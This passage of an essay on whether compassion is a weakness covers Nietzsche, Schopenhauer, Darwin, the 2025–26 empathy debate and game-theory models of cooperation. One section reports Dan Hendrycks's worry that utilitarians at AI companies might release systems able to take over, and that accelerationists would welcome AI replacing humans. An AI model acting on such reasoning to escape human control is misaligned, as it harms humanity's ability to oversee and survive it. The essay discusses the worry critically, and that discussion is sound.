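Nietzsche's history is largely guesswork. Old meanings of words may show how nobles talked, but not who first praised mercy or why. Some of the earliest surviving praise comes from rulers. Hammurabi, king of Babylon around 1750 BC, announced in the prologue to his laws that the gods had chosen him to stop the strong from harming the weak. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 260 BC and then had his remorse for the dead and deported carved on rocks across his empire. Both men were powerful, though they may have been trying to improve their reputations. Nietzsche himself says in *The Antichrist* that Buddhism, which values compassion highly, had its home among the upper and educated classes.

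Even if his history were correct, it would not directly show whether compassion is good. Rejecting an idea only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Tenants who campaign for a law requiring landlords to repair leaking roofs clearly stand to benefit from it, but it may still be a good law.

In a section he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, Nietzsche remarks that a morality might have grown out of an error, and that discovering this would have no bearing on its value. He seems to use history mainly to shake his readers' certainty that compassion must be good. He argues against compassion by a separate standard, whether it makes human beings stronger and greater.

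A belief's origin can still weaken the evidence for it, as in Street's debunking argument. Slaves would presumably have praised mercy whether or not it was good. But the same is true of nobles who praised pride and conquest, so the argument discredits their morality at least as much. We therefore have to judge compassion in another way, for example by what it does for the people who give and receive it.

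Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Nietzsche admired when young and later made his main opponent on this subject, argued in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) that an act has moral worth only if it comes from compassion. He says that people have three basic motives: egoism, the desire for one's own good; malice, the desire for another's harm; and compassion, the desire for another's good. Nobody gives moral credit for egoism or malice, so he concludes that moral worth must come from compassion. Compassion leads us first to avoid harming others, which he calls justice, and then to help them.

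Schopenhauer tests the idea on two young men, Caius and Titus. Each plans to murder a rival in love, is sure he won't be found out, and decides against it at the last moment. Caius explains that the principle behind the murder could not be a law for all rational beings, or gives one of several other reasons that Schopenhauer takes from philosophy. Titus says that when he began making arrangements, he had to think about what was about to happen to the other man, felt sorry for him, and couldn't go on. Schopenhauer asks which of the two we would rather trust with our lives.

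Most people would probably choose Titus, but his compassion depended on picturing his victim. If the rival had been a name on a list in a distant city, Titus might have felt very little, while Caius's principle would have protected the man just as well. Schopenhauer also goes too far when he denies that anything done from duty has moral worth. The nurse's colleague who changes dressings gently because she thinks she ought to is surely doing something good.

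Nietzsche denied that compassion is as selfless as Schopenhauer thought. In section 133 of *Daybreak* (1881), he suspects that someone who jumps into the water after a drowning man has unconscious motives, such as wanting to escape the feeling of helplessness or the shame of being a coward. Even if Nietzsche is often right, the rescuer may also care about the drowning man. Psychologists have since tried to separate these motives by experiment.

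The two philosophers disagree mainly about how much suffering matters. Schopenhauer thought it was the central fact of life, while Nietzsche cared most about human greatness and thought that suffering often contributed to it. Anyone who thinks that suffering matters at all has some reason to value a trait that relieves it. To defend the value claim, Nietzsche would have to show that only greatness matters, or that compassion usually does more harm to greatness than its benefits justify. He often asserts the second, but it is partly a factual claim about how compassion affects people, and he gives little evidence for it.

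Schopenhauer would have agreed with Bostrom about intelligence. He believed that teaching could correct a man's ideas about how to get what he wanted, but could not change what he wanted.

### Spencer and Darwin

In the nineteenth century, biology seemed to support the claim that compassion belongs to the weak. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that people unfit to live die, and that it is best they should. He opposed state relief for the poor because he thought it helped the unfit to multiply. In 1864 he coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Critics later called such views social Darwinism, though *Social Statics* appeared eight years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

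Spencer made the handicap claim about help that the state forces people to pay for. He approved of private charity, especially when it helped people help themselves, and he expected sympathy to grow as societies became more peaceful.

His argument goes wrong when it infers what ought to survive from what does survive. "Fittest" means best suited to the surroundings. A tapeworm is extremely well suited to the human gut, but that doesn't give it a right to be there.

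Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that communities with the largest number of highly sympathetic members would flourish best and raise the most offspring, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that compassion is a handicap. Biologists have since worked out the conditions under which selection can favour such helping. But Darwin also worried that asylums, poor laws and vaccination kept weak people alive to have children, which he thought must harm the human race.

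Darwin nevertheless opposed neglecting the weak. He argued that a surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he knows he is acting for the patient's good, but that neglecting the weak on purpose would be a great and certain evil now for the sake of a benefit that might never come. He also thought we could not suppress our sympathy, even for hard-headed reasons, without damaging the noblest part of our nature. He therefore accepted part of the handicap claim but rejected the value claim. His worry about heredity was poorly founded, since someone who would have died of smallpox without a vaccine may be healthy in every other way.

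### The empathy debate of 2025 and 2026

Recent critics mostly attack empathy, and several say they favour compassion. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued for "rational compassion" in *Against Empathy* (2016). The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics* explains that by empathy he meant feeling what someone else feels. He objected that it draws our attention to a single visible victim, such as a child who has fallen down a well, and away from the many children whose lives poverty ruins. It also favours people who resemble us.

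Bloom argues that shared feeling is a poor guide for people who want to help, which is roughly what Seneca and Spinoza thought. He doesn't make any of the four claims about compassion. One can reply to his argument that a person who felt nothing for the child in the well might not think about the other children at all, since some people start by caring about one person and only later look at the statistics.

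Elon Musk applies the claim to whole societies. In a podcast interview with Joe Rogan released on 28 February 2025, he said that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". Wolf explains in *Elon Musk wants to save Western civilization from empathy* that Musk was talking about California's decision to offer health insurance to poor people in the country illegally. Musk thought that Democrats were using such policies to bring in future voters. Wolf points out that noncitizens cannot legally vote in federal elections and that people who enter the country illegally have no direct way to become citizens.

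The short quotation makes Musk sound more hostile to compassion than he was. In the longer transcript from Films For Action (2025), he says a moment earlier that he believes in empathy and that "you should care about other people", but that people also need empathy "for civilization as a whole". He compared empathy to a bug in a program that others can exploit. So he was making the handicap claim about groups and explicitly rejecting the value claim.

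People can take advantage of a kind person or a kind country, but this is a reason to guard against exploitation rather than to abandon compassion. Musk would need to show that more compassionate societies generally do worse than less compassionate ones, and one state's insurance policy is not enough evidence for that. In Broadview's *I study empathy—Elon Musk gets it all wrong* (2025), a social psychologist argues that his reasoning rests on false assumptions.

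Musk took the phrase "suicidal empathy" from Gad Saad, a Canadian professor of marketing with a background in evolutionary psychology, whose book *Suicidal Empathy: Dying to Be Kind* came out in May 2026. Saad calls empathy a "noble virtue" but, according to The Objective Standard's *Suicidal Empathy Misdiagnoses A Real Societal Problem*, thinks it must have limits based on reciprocity, and that people should feel it at the right time, in the right amount and towards the right targets. He argues that empathy helped our ancestors survive but now often "misfires", so that people care more about criminals than about their victims.

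UnHerd's *‘Suicidal empathy’ is fake science* (2026) describes the more interesting part of his argument, which is that someone who is conspicuously kind to dangerous people may gain a reputation for goodness while the whole group bears the risk. If so, such kindness could spread even though it harmed the group. This form of the handicap claim is coherent and could be true in particular cases.

Saad's evidence is mostly a collection of cases. Martha McKay forgave the man who, at sixteen, had murdered her mother and cousin. She petitioned for his early release and gave him a job, and he murdered her too. Such cases don't show how often forgiveness ends this way, because released prisoners who don't reoffend rarely make the news. Other examples don't fit the theory. The Objective Standard's reviewer found no evidence that empathy inspired a disastrous Jaguar advertisement that Saad blames on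 it. The reviewer also objects to Saad's criticism of a district attorney who asked for life without parole, which is hardly suicidal, instead of the death penalty for the murderer of Laken Riley, a nursing student.

In several of Saad's cases, people don't seem to have acted out of compassion. He attributes much of the behaviour to guilt about being born in the West and to a wish to look good. *Suicidal empathy*, a favourable review by Eyre, cites Saad's example of British police and officials who failed for decades to stop gangs from sexually exploiting girls because they feared being accused of bigotry. They were afraid for their own reputations, and more compassion for the girls would have made them act sooner.

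The Bulwark accepts that empathy can harm the person who feels it, as when someone stays in an abusive relationship to avoid hurting their partner, but adds that few people would dispute this. It is harder to say when empathy has gone too far, and The Objective Standard complains that Saad gives no principle for deciding. Its reviewer blames altruism instead, by which he means a morality that demands self-sacrifice. His view comes closer to the value claim than anything in Saad's book, but benevolence doesn't require giving up everything for others.

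In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies a related worry to artificial intelligence. He is concerned about utilitarians, who hold that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible and count everyone's equally. If AIs could be happy, there might one day be so many of them that their wellbeing far outweighed ours. If the public voted to keep humans in control, some utilitarians at AI companies might think this would deprive future AIs of too much wellbeing, and release systems able to take over, even at some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

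Hendrycks also criticises accelerationists, who repeat Spencer's mistake about survival. They welcome the replacement of humans by AI because they expect AI to be fitter. He cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction for that kind of reason, and about 10% because they think AI will be morally better than we are. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, partly because their view sounds kind.

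In this version of the handicap claim, the handicap is impartial concern for others, and the whole human species loses by it. Hendrycks also thinks impartiality is a moral mistake. He prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which each person weights others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are to that person. Under this theory, a parent cares most about their own child but can still feel compassion for strangers.

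Some arithmetic shows what the weights have to do. Let each of 8 billion humans count for 1, and let each of *N* equally happy AIs count for *c*. The AIs outweigh the humans when

*N* × *c* > 8 × 10⁹

With equal weights (*c* = 1), this takes just over 8 billion AIs. If each AI counts for a millionth as much as a human, it takes about 8 × 10¹⁵, which is still a small number to someone who imagines filling the cosmos with AIs. A small fixed weight therefore only postpones the problem. Avoiding it would require weights that keep shrinking as the AIs multiply, or a limit on how much all distant beings together can count.

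Such a limit has its own problems. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter reports that the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The commenter also worries that weighting by connection could justify favouring one's own sex or race, though Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism. Another commenter objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

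The word "compassion" in his title is also misleading. AIs that nobody has built are not suffering, so there is nothing for compassion to relieve. Wanting to fill the universe with happy beings is a wish to increase total happiness, and a compassionate person might not share it. Commenters in the discussion point out that even impartial utilitarians can have good reasons to protect humanity, because AIs might turn out to feel nothing or to be miserable.

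## How natural selection can favour helping others

Darwin expected communities with many sympathetic members to flourish, but it is hard to see how natural selection could have produced such members. Suppose a gene makes an animal help others. Each act of help reduces the helper's expected number of offspring by *c* and increases another animal's by a larger amount, *b*. Animals without the gene receive as much help but give none, so they should leave more offspring in every generation until the gene dies out.

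The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, puts the problem in a simple model. In a population of *N* animals, *i* are helpers, and their help falls equally on everyone else. The average payoffs are:

- helper: *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c*
- non-helper: *bi*/(*N* − 1)

A non-helper gets *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) more than a helper, however many helpers there are. For example, if *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and half of 100 animals are helpers, a helper gets about 0.48 and a non-helper about 1.52. If all of them helped, each would get 2, and if none did, each would get nothing. Selection therefore drives the population towards having no helpers, even though this gives the lowest average payoff.

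This is the handicap claim in mathematical form, and it is correct if help reaches helpers and non-helpers alike. Nowak describes five mechanisms that can prevent this, each with its own condition:

| Mechanism | Selection can favour helping if | When *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness *r* must be above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | The chance *w* of meeting again must be above 1/3 |
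| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | The chance *q* of knowing someone's reputation must be above 1/3 |
| Networks | *b*/*c* > *k* | The average number of neighbours *k* must be below 3 |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | The maximum group size *n* must be less than twice the number of groups *m* |

### Relatives, neighbours and groups

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping relatives. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that two animals have the same copy of a gene because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If a gene makes an animal help a relative, the helper has *c* fewer offspring and the relative has *b* more. The relative shares the gene only with probability *r*, so the gene spreads if *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule.

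With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling, because half of 3 is more than 1, but not a cousin, because an eighth of 3 is less than 1. J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked, before Hamilton, that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. On average, two brothers or eight cousins share as many copies of the gene as Haldane carries himself, so if he died saving them, the expected number of copies would stay the same.

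Selection changes how common a gene is compared with its alternatives. Help that goes to random members of the population benefits carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, so it gives a gene for helping no advantage. Help that goes to relatives can give it one, because they are more likely than average to carry the same gene. This is why the reasoning doesn't extend to helping everyone, even though we share nearly all our DNA with strangers.

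The animals don't need to understand any of this, because selection can favour a rule of thumb that works on average, even if it sometimes directs help to the wrong recipient. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick is begging in its nest, which is usually its own. When a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler works hard to feed a chick of another species.

Helpers can also benefit from living near one another. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied populations in which each individual interacts only with its neighbours in a network. Cooperators help every neighbour, whatever the neighbour does. Selection favours cooperators if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, the average number of neighbours.

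The reason is clearest when an individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to form clusters. On average, a cooperator competing for the place has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it. That extra neighbour provides a benefit of *b*, but the cooperator loses *c* by helping each of its *k* neighbours. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation can spread around a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not across a square grid, where everyone has four. Clusters give cooperators no such advantage if individuals from the whole population compete to reproduce first and the winner's offspring then replaces a random neighbour.

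Group selection is closer to what Darwin had in mind. In Nowak's model, individuals help only within their group and reproduce according to their payoff. A group that reaches the maximum size, *n*, may split in two. When it does, another group dies out, so the number of groups stays at *m*. Defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. When selection is weak and groups rarely split, cooperation can evolve if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and a maximum group size of 30, the condition holds for twenty groups but not for ten.

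It may seem impossible for cooperators to lose in every group and still win overall. But take two groups of ten, one with nine cooperators and one defector, the other with one cooperator and nine defectors. By Nowak's formulas, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1:

| | Average cooperator | Average defector |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Mostly defecting group | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Both groups together | 1.40 | 0.60 |

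The cooperators do better overall because nine of the ten live in the group where help is plentiful. But defectors are becoming more common inside each group, so this advantage will not last unless something keeps the groups different.

Biologists have argued about group selection for decades. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. George Williams replied in 1966 that the descendants of an animal that bred freely would take over such a group from within, and most biologists came to agree with him. The newer dispute is about whether models like Nowak's describe anything different from kin selection. West, Griffin and Gardner think both describe the same process. Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in 2010 that the theory built on Hamilton's rule was unnecessary, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the theory.

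The two groups of ten show why many people think the theories are equivalent. On average, 80% of a cooperator's companions are cooperators, compared with 20% of a defector's. If we take *r* to be the difference, 0.6, Hamilton's rule gives 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8, which is the cooperators' lead in the last row of the table. Under either theory, cooperation wins because its benefits go mostly to other cooperators, so the dispute makes little difference to the handicap claim.

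### Axelrod's tournaments

People also help those who are neither relatives nor members of a small, closed group. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points out that human cooperation networks extend well beyond kin. As one explanation, Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour.

Let *w* be the probability, after each meeting, that the same two individuals will meet again, so that they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. Suppose that both help at the first meeting and afterwards do whatever the other did last time. Each gains *b* − *c* every time, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. Someone who never helps gets *b* from such a partner once and then nothing. So the reciprocators do better among themselves if

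(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, they need more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again.

Researchers usually study reciprocity with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its most common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who always defect therefore earn a third as much as two who always cooperate.

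Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to send in computer programs to play this game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, a program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, in which entrants did not know how long the matches would last. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

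Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it cooperates again as soon as its opponent does, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand. Because it defects only after its opponent has, it finishes each match either level or five points behind. It won the tournaments because it earned many points with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another.

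These famous results came from only two groups of opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random numbers Borufsen's program might have won the original tournament.

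The opponents also cooperated unusually often, in about 75% of moves, probably because many of the people who wrote them had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would do well when paired with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. A computer had optimised most of the leading programs by trial and error. These programs cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker opponents, so success did not depend on cooperating with everyone. But the winner cooperated in 76% of its moves, compared with an average of 63% for the whole field.

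### When tit for tat resists invasion

A tournament measures how well a strategy does against one set of opponents. To find out whether tit for tat would last in an evolving population, we can suppose that everyone plays it and ask whether a newcomer with a different strategy could do better.

Tit for tat remembers only the last move, so a newcomer faces one of two situations: tit for tat is about to cooperate or about to defect. If cooperating is the newcomer's best move in the first situation, the two will cooperate for ever. Otherwise the newcomer should defect, and then either defect again or make peace by cooperating and start over. That leaves only two rivals to check, one that always defects and one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. With a probability *w* of another round, the expected totals against tit for tat are:

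- tit for tat: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- always defect: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
- alternate: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

If *w* is the chance of another round, tit for tat does at least as well as constant defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, which means *w* ≥ 2/3. Tit for tat therefore resists every possible invader if *w* is at least 2/3, which corresponds to an average of at least three rounds.

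However, a population of constant defectors also resists a single tit-for-tat player, who loses the first round with each of them and gains nothing afterwards. Reciprocity can start only if a few reciprocators meet one another often enough. Let *w* = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a constant defector, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. If a fraction *p* of the reciprocators' games are with each other, they do better than the defectors around them when

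30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10

so *p* has to be more than 1/21, or about 5%. A small cluster is enough, and relatives who live near each other might provide one.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat's main weakness is that it cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, perhaps because a message was lost. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens. The next mistake may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to make both defect at once. In a very long game, even if mistakes are rare, two tit-for-tat players both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, take turns defecting in half, and both defect in the remaining quarter. They average 2.25 points per round instead of 3, the same as if each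 chose moves by tossing a coin.

When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of going wrong, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, below the average of 65%, while tit for tat cooperated in 70%. This is some evidence for the handicap claim, although Knight and colleagues point out that the original entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known there would be mistakes.

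Generous tit for tat deals with mistakes by always returning cooperation and sometimes forgiving a defection. How often can it afford to? Let *g* be the probability that it forgives, and suppose the game nearly always continues. An opponent who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3. With probability 1 − *g*, generous tit for tat retaliates, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay if

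2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*)

so *g* can be at most 1/3. A constant defector would get 5*g* + (1 − *g*) per round, which is no more than 3 as long as *g* is at most 1/2, so the first limit is the one that matters. With these payoffs, generous tit for tat therefore forgives one defection in three.

If one of two such players defects by accident, the feud has a one-in-three chance of ending each round, so there are only two retaliations on average. The chance that it continues after five opportunities to forgive is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

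Another strategy, called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. But a player who accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates earns 5 points and keeps defecting.

### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the other to accept an unfair share. Before then, forgiving strategies had done well for long enough that many researchers thought reciprocity explained how natural selection can favour helping others.

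One of their extortion strategies bases each move on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the opponent defected, 7/26 if only the extortioner defected, and 0 if both defected. In a long game, the extortioner's gain above 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, will be three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

The opponent can still choose how many points there are to divide. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 points per round and the extortioner gets 3.73, but if it always defects, both get 1. An opponent who only tries to increase its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully and accept the unequal split. To resist, it has to accept a lower score in the hope that the extortioner will change.

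Two extortioners who meet each other get nothing above 1, since each can have three times the other's gain only if both gains are zero. The ruthless may therefore not come out ahead in an evolving population, where a successful strategy becomes common and has to play against itself. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied this case in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

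Stewart and Plotkin found that a different kind of strategy, which they call generous, wins in all but very small populations. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who does the same. If cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its opponent, which is the reverse of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Each population started with extortion, and on average the populations evolved to generosity.

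An example shows how a strategy can lose every match and still take over a population. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, full cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives 0. Suppose an extortioner always gains three times as much as its opponent, and a generous player keeps its opponent's shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff to 60% of its own. When the two meet, both conditions hold only if the extortioner gets 1 and the generous player gets 1/3.

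A single generous player among 99 extortioners loses to all of them but averages 1/3. The extortioners get nothing from one another and 1 from the generous player, so they average about 0.01. In a population of two, the extortioner wins, because beating the opponent is the same as doing best. With these payoffs, a single generous player has the advantage in any population of more than four. Once generous players are common, they earn about 2 each, while an extortioner among them earns only 1.

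Generosity has a limit here too, because a player who absorbs nearly the whole loss is too easy to exploit. In a population of *N*, a generous strategy of this kind can resist every possible rival only if the opponent loses at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) times as much as the player using the strategy. In a population of 100, that is just over half as much.

Generosity's advantage also depends on extortioners having to play against each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation get started. But extortion has much better prospects when the players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because members of the same population then never play each other.

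People don't always resist extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may be more willing to punish a greedy person than a greedy program, since a program can't feel ashamed or learn a lesson. Still, Stewart and Plotkin's result concerns which strategies spread over many generations, and an individual facing an extortioner may well do best to give in.

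### Reputation and the unconditional helper

Two people who will never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if others hear about what they do. Under indirect reciprocity, people help a stranger unless they know that the stranger refuses to help others. Let *q* be the probability of knowing someone's reputation. A helper among such people gains *b* − *c* from receiving help once and giving it once. A defector gets help only from those who don't know its reputation, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Helping does better if *q* > *c*/*b*. Keeping track of reputations takes a good memory and a lot of gossip, which may be why only humans seem to practise indirect reciprocity in its full form.

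A reputation also depends on how people judge what they hear, such as whether they think worse of someone for refusing to help a known cheat. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of norms for making these judgements and found that selection favoured a simple rule. People gain a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Under this rule, a nurse who dressed a notorious thief's burns as carefully as anyone else's would lose her good name. Few of us would think less of her, so the fact that a norm spreads doesn't show that it is a good one.

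Unconditional helpers also cause trouble for others. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, someone who always cooperates looks exactly like everyone else and earns the same. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance. Let *w* = 0.9 again, so that these two kinds of player earn 30 points from each other. A constant defector gets only 14 points from a tit-for-tat player but 50 from an unconditional cooperator. If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates unconditionally, a defector does better than everyone else when

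14(1 − *x*) + 50*x* > 30

which happens once *x* is more than 4/9. As the defectors spread, the unconditional cooperators suffer most, since they get nothing from a defector while tit for tat gets 9.

Musk and Saad are therefore right that others can exploit indiscriminate kindness, and that a group can suffer when too many of its members practise it. But the same models are strong evidence against the broader claim that helping others is a handicap. Constant defectors do badly once they have only each other to exploit, and so do extortioners. Whether or not the helpers feel anything, strategies that help others can persist or spread when enough of the help reaches relatives, partners who will return it or other helpers. These strategies can succeed even if they forgive defections, and forgiving helps them when mistakes are common.

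## Compassion as an evolved feeling and as a sign of strength

The models of cooperation work whether or not anyone has feelings. Biologists call tit for tat a strategy, but they mean only a rule for how to behave, which a simple program can follow. People, however, often do feel something when they help. Even if compassion spread because it benefited those who felt it, compassionate people aren't necessarily helping for the sake of that benefit.

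### What selection favoured and what people want

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr explained why this inference fails, using the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes of its departure were conditions acting on the bird at the time, such as shorter days and a sudden cold spell. The ultimate cause, which the warbler presumably knew nothing about, was that warblers eat insects, so birds that stayed for the winter starved and left no descendants.

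Human desires also have both kinds of explanation. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet couples who use contraception want each other without wanting a child. Parental love spread because it passed on the parents' genes, but parents who learn that the hospital gave them the wrong baby usually go on loving the child they raised.

So "compassion is a strategy" is a claim about why our ancestors came to have the feeling. To find out what compassionate people want, we need psychological evidence, which Daniel Batson and his colleagues looked for in 1981. Each of 44 women watched another student, Elaine, apparently suffer electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Half the women believed Elaine was very like them, which Batson expected to increase their concern for her. Separately, half knew they could stop watching after two of the ten rounds, while the others would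 have to watch them all.

Someone who helps only to end their own discomfort should leave if leaving is easy. Among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, only 2 of 11 helped when they could leave early, compared with 7 of 11 when they couldn't. But among those who thought she was like them, 10 of 11 helped even when they could leave. These groups are very small, and leaving wouldn't necessarily have spared the women from feeling guilty. Still, the result is hard to explain if compassion is only a wish to stop seeing something unpleasant.

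Robert Cialdini and his colleagues offered another explanation in 1997. They asked people to imagine that a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative had been evicted from their home. According to a review by Goetz and colleagues, how close people felt to the person fully accounted for the link between compassion and willingness to help. Cialdini suggested that we see part of ourselves in those we feel close to, so helping them is not entirely selfless. But a woman who feels very close to her sister still knows that her sister is the one who lost her home, and wants her sister to have somewhere to live.

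### Three possible origins

Goetz and colleagues bring together three evolutionary accounts of compassion, which could all be true at once.

The best-supported account is that compassion began with the care of offspring. Human babies depend on others for longer than the young of any other mammal, so a parent who was moved by a baby's crying would have raised more children. If compassion began this way, signs of helplessness should trigger it especially easily, and crying babies and malnourished children are among its most reliable triggers. Carers in very different cultures also use soothing touch and similar sounds, for both relatives and non-relatives. Chimpanzees and bonobos care for wounded members of their own species, which suggests that some of this is older than humanity.

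Another possibility is that people preferred compassionate mates, who would be more likely to look after the children. Young people in many cultures ranked kindness or good character as the quality they most wanted in a partner. Most of these surveys didn't involve real partners, so they can't show whether people choose as they say, but in a speed-dating study both men and women were more interested in people who seemed warm. In his doctoral thesis, Barclay (2005) found that women preferred altruistic men to neutral ones for long-term relationships. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what people want now, and Goetz and her colleagues admit that nobody has tested whether compassionate partners are more faithful.

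Compassion may also have helped people cooperate with non-relatives. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that sympathy moves us to help where help does the most good, while gratitude moves us to repay it and anger protects us from cheats. If so, compassionate people would make attractive friends. Children high in empathy and compassion do have richer friendships, and agreeable teenagers have more friends than disagreeable ones. But these are correlations, and having good friends might also make a child kinder.

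### Why a sincere feeling can do better than calculation

The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions within Reason* (1988) why a feeling might serve someone better than carefully pursuing their own interests. Suppose two people want to open a restaurant. One will cook and the other will keep the accounts, and either could cheat without being caught. If both care only about money, each expects the other to cheat, so they never open the restaurant. A person who would feel terrible about cheating wouldn't do it, and if others can recognise this, she will find partners. Someone who cares only about money can promise to be honest, but everyone knows he will have a reason to break his promise when he gets the chance to cheat.

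Frank illustrates this with some numbers. Two honest partners get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat works with an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets nothing. For a cost of 1, anyone can find out what a possible partner is like. Let *h* be the fraction of people who are honest. An honest person who picks a partner at random gets 4*h* on average, while one who checks first and picks another honest person gets 4 − 1 = 3. So checking is worthwhile if

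4*h* < 3

which means that fewer than three quarters of people are honest. In that case the honest find each other and get 3, while the cheats have only other cheats to work with and get 2, so honesty spreads. Once more than three quarters are honest, people stop checking. Cheats then get 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which is 2 more than honest people get, so cheating spreads again. The population settles at about three quarters honest.

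In this model, honesty survives even when partners meet only once and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. But it never eliminates cheating, because cheats do well in a trusting population.

This argument depends on people being able to recognise sincerity. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993 by letting strangers talk for half an hour before they played a single-round prisoner's dilemma in private. More than half of the players whose partners expected them to defect did so, compared with about a quarter of all players. People's predictions were therefore better than chance, but they were often wrong, so a good actor could still pass as sincere.

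Frank's argument applies to guilt and a sense of honour as well as to compassion. Compassion does seem to have recognisable signs, though. Goetz and colleagues conclude that people express it through characteristic kinds of touch, posture and voice.

### Giving as a display

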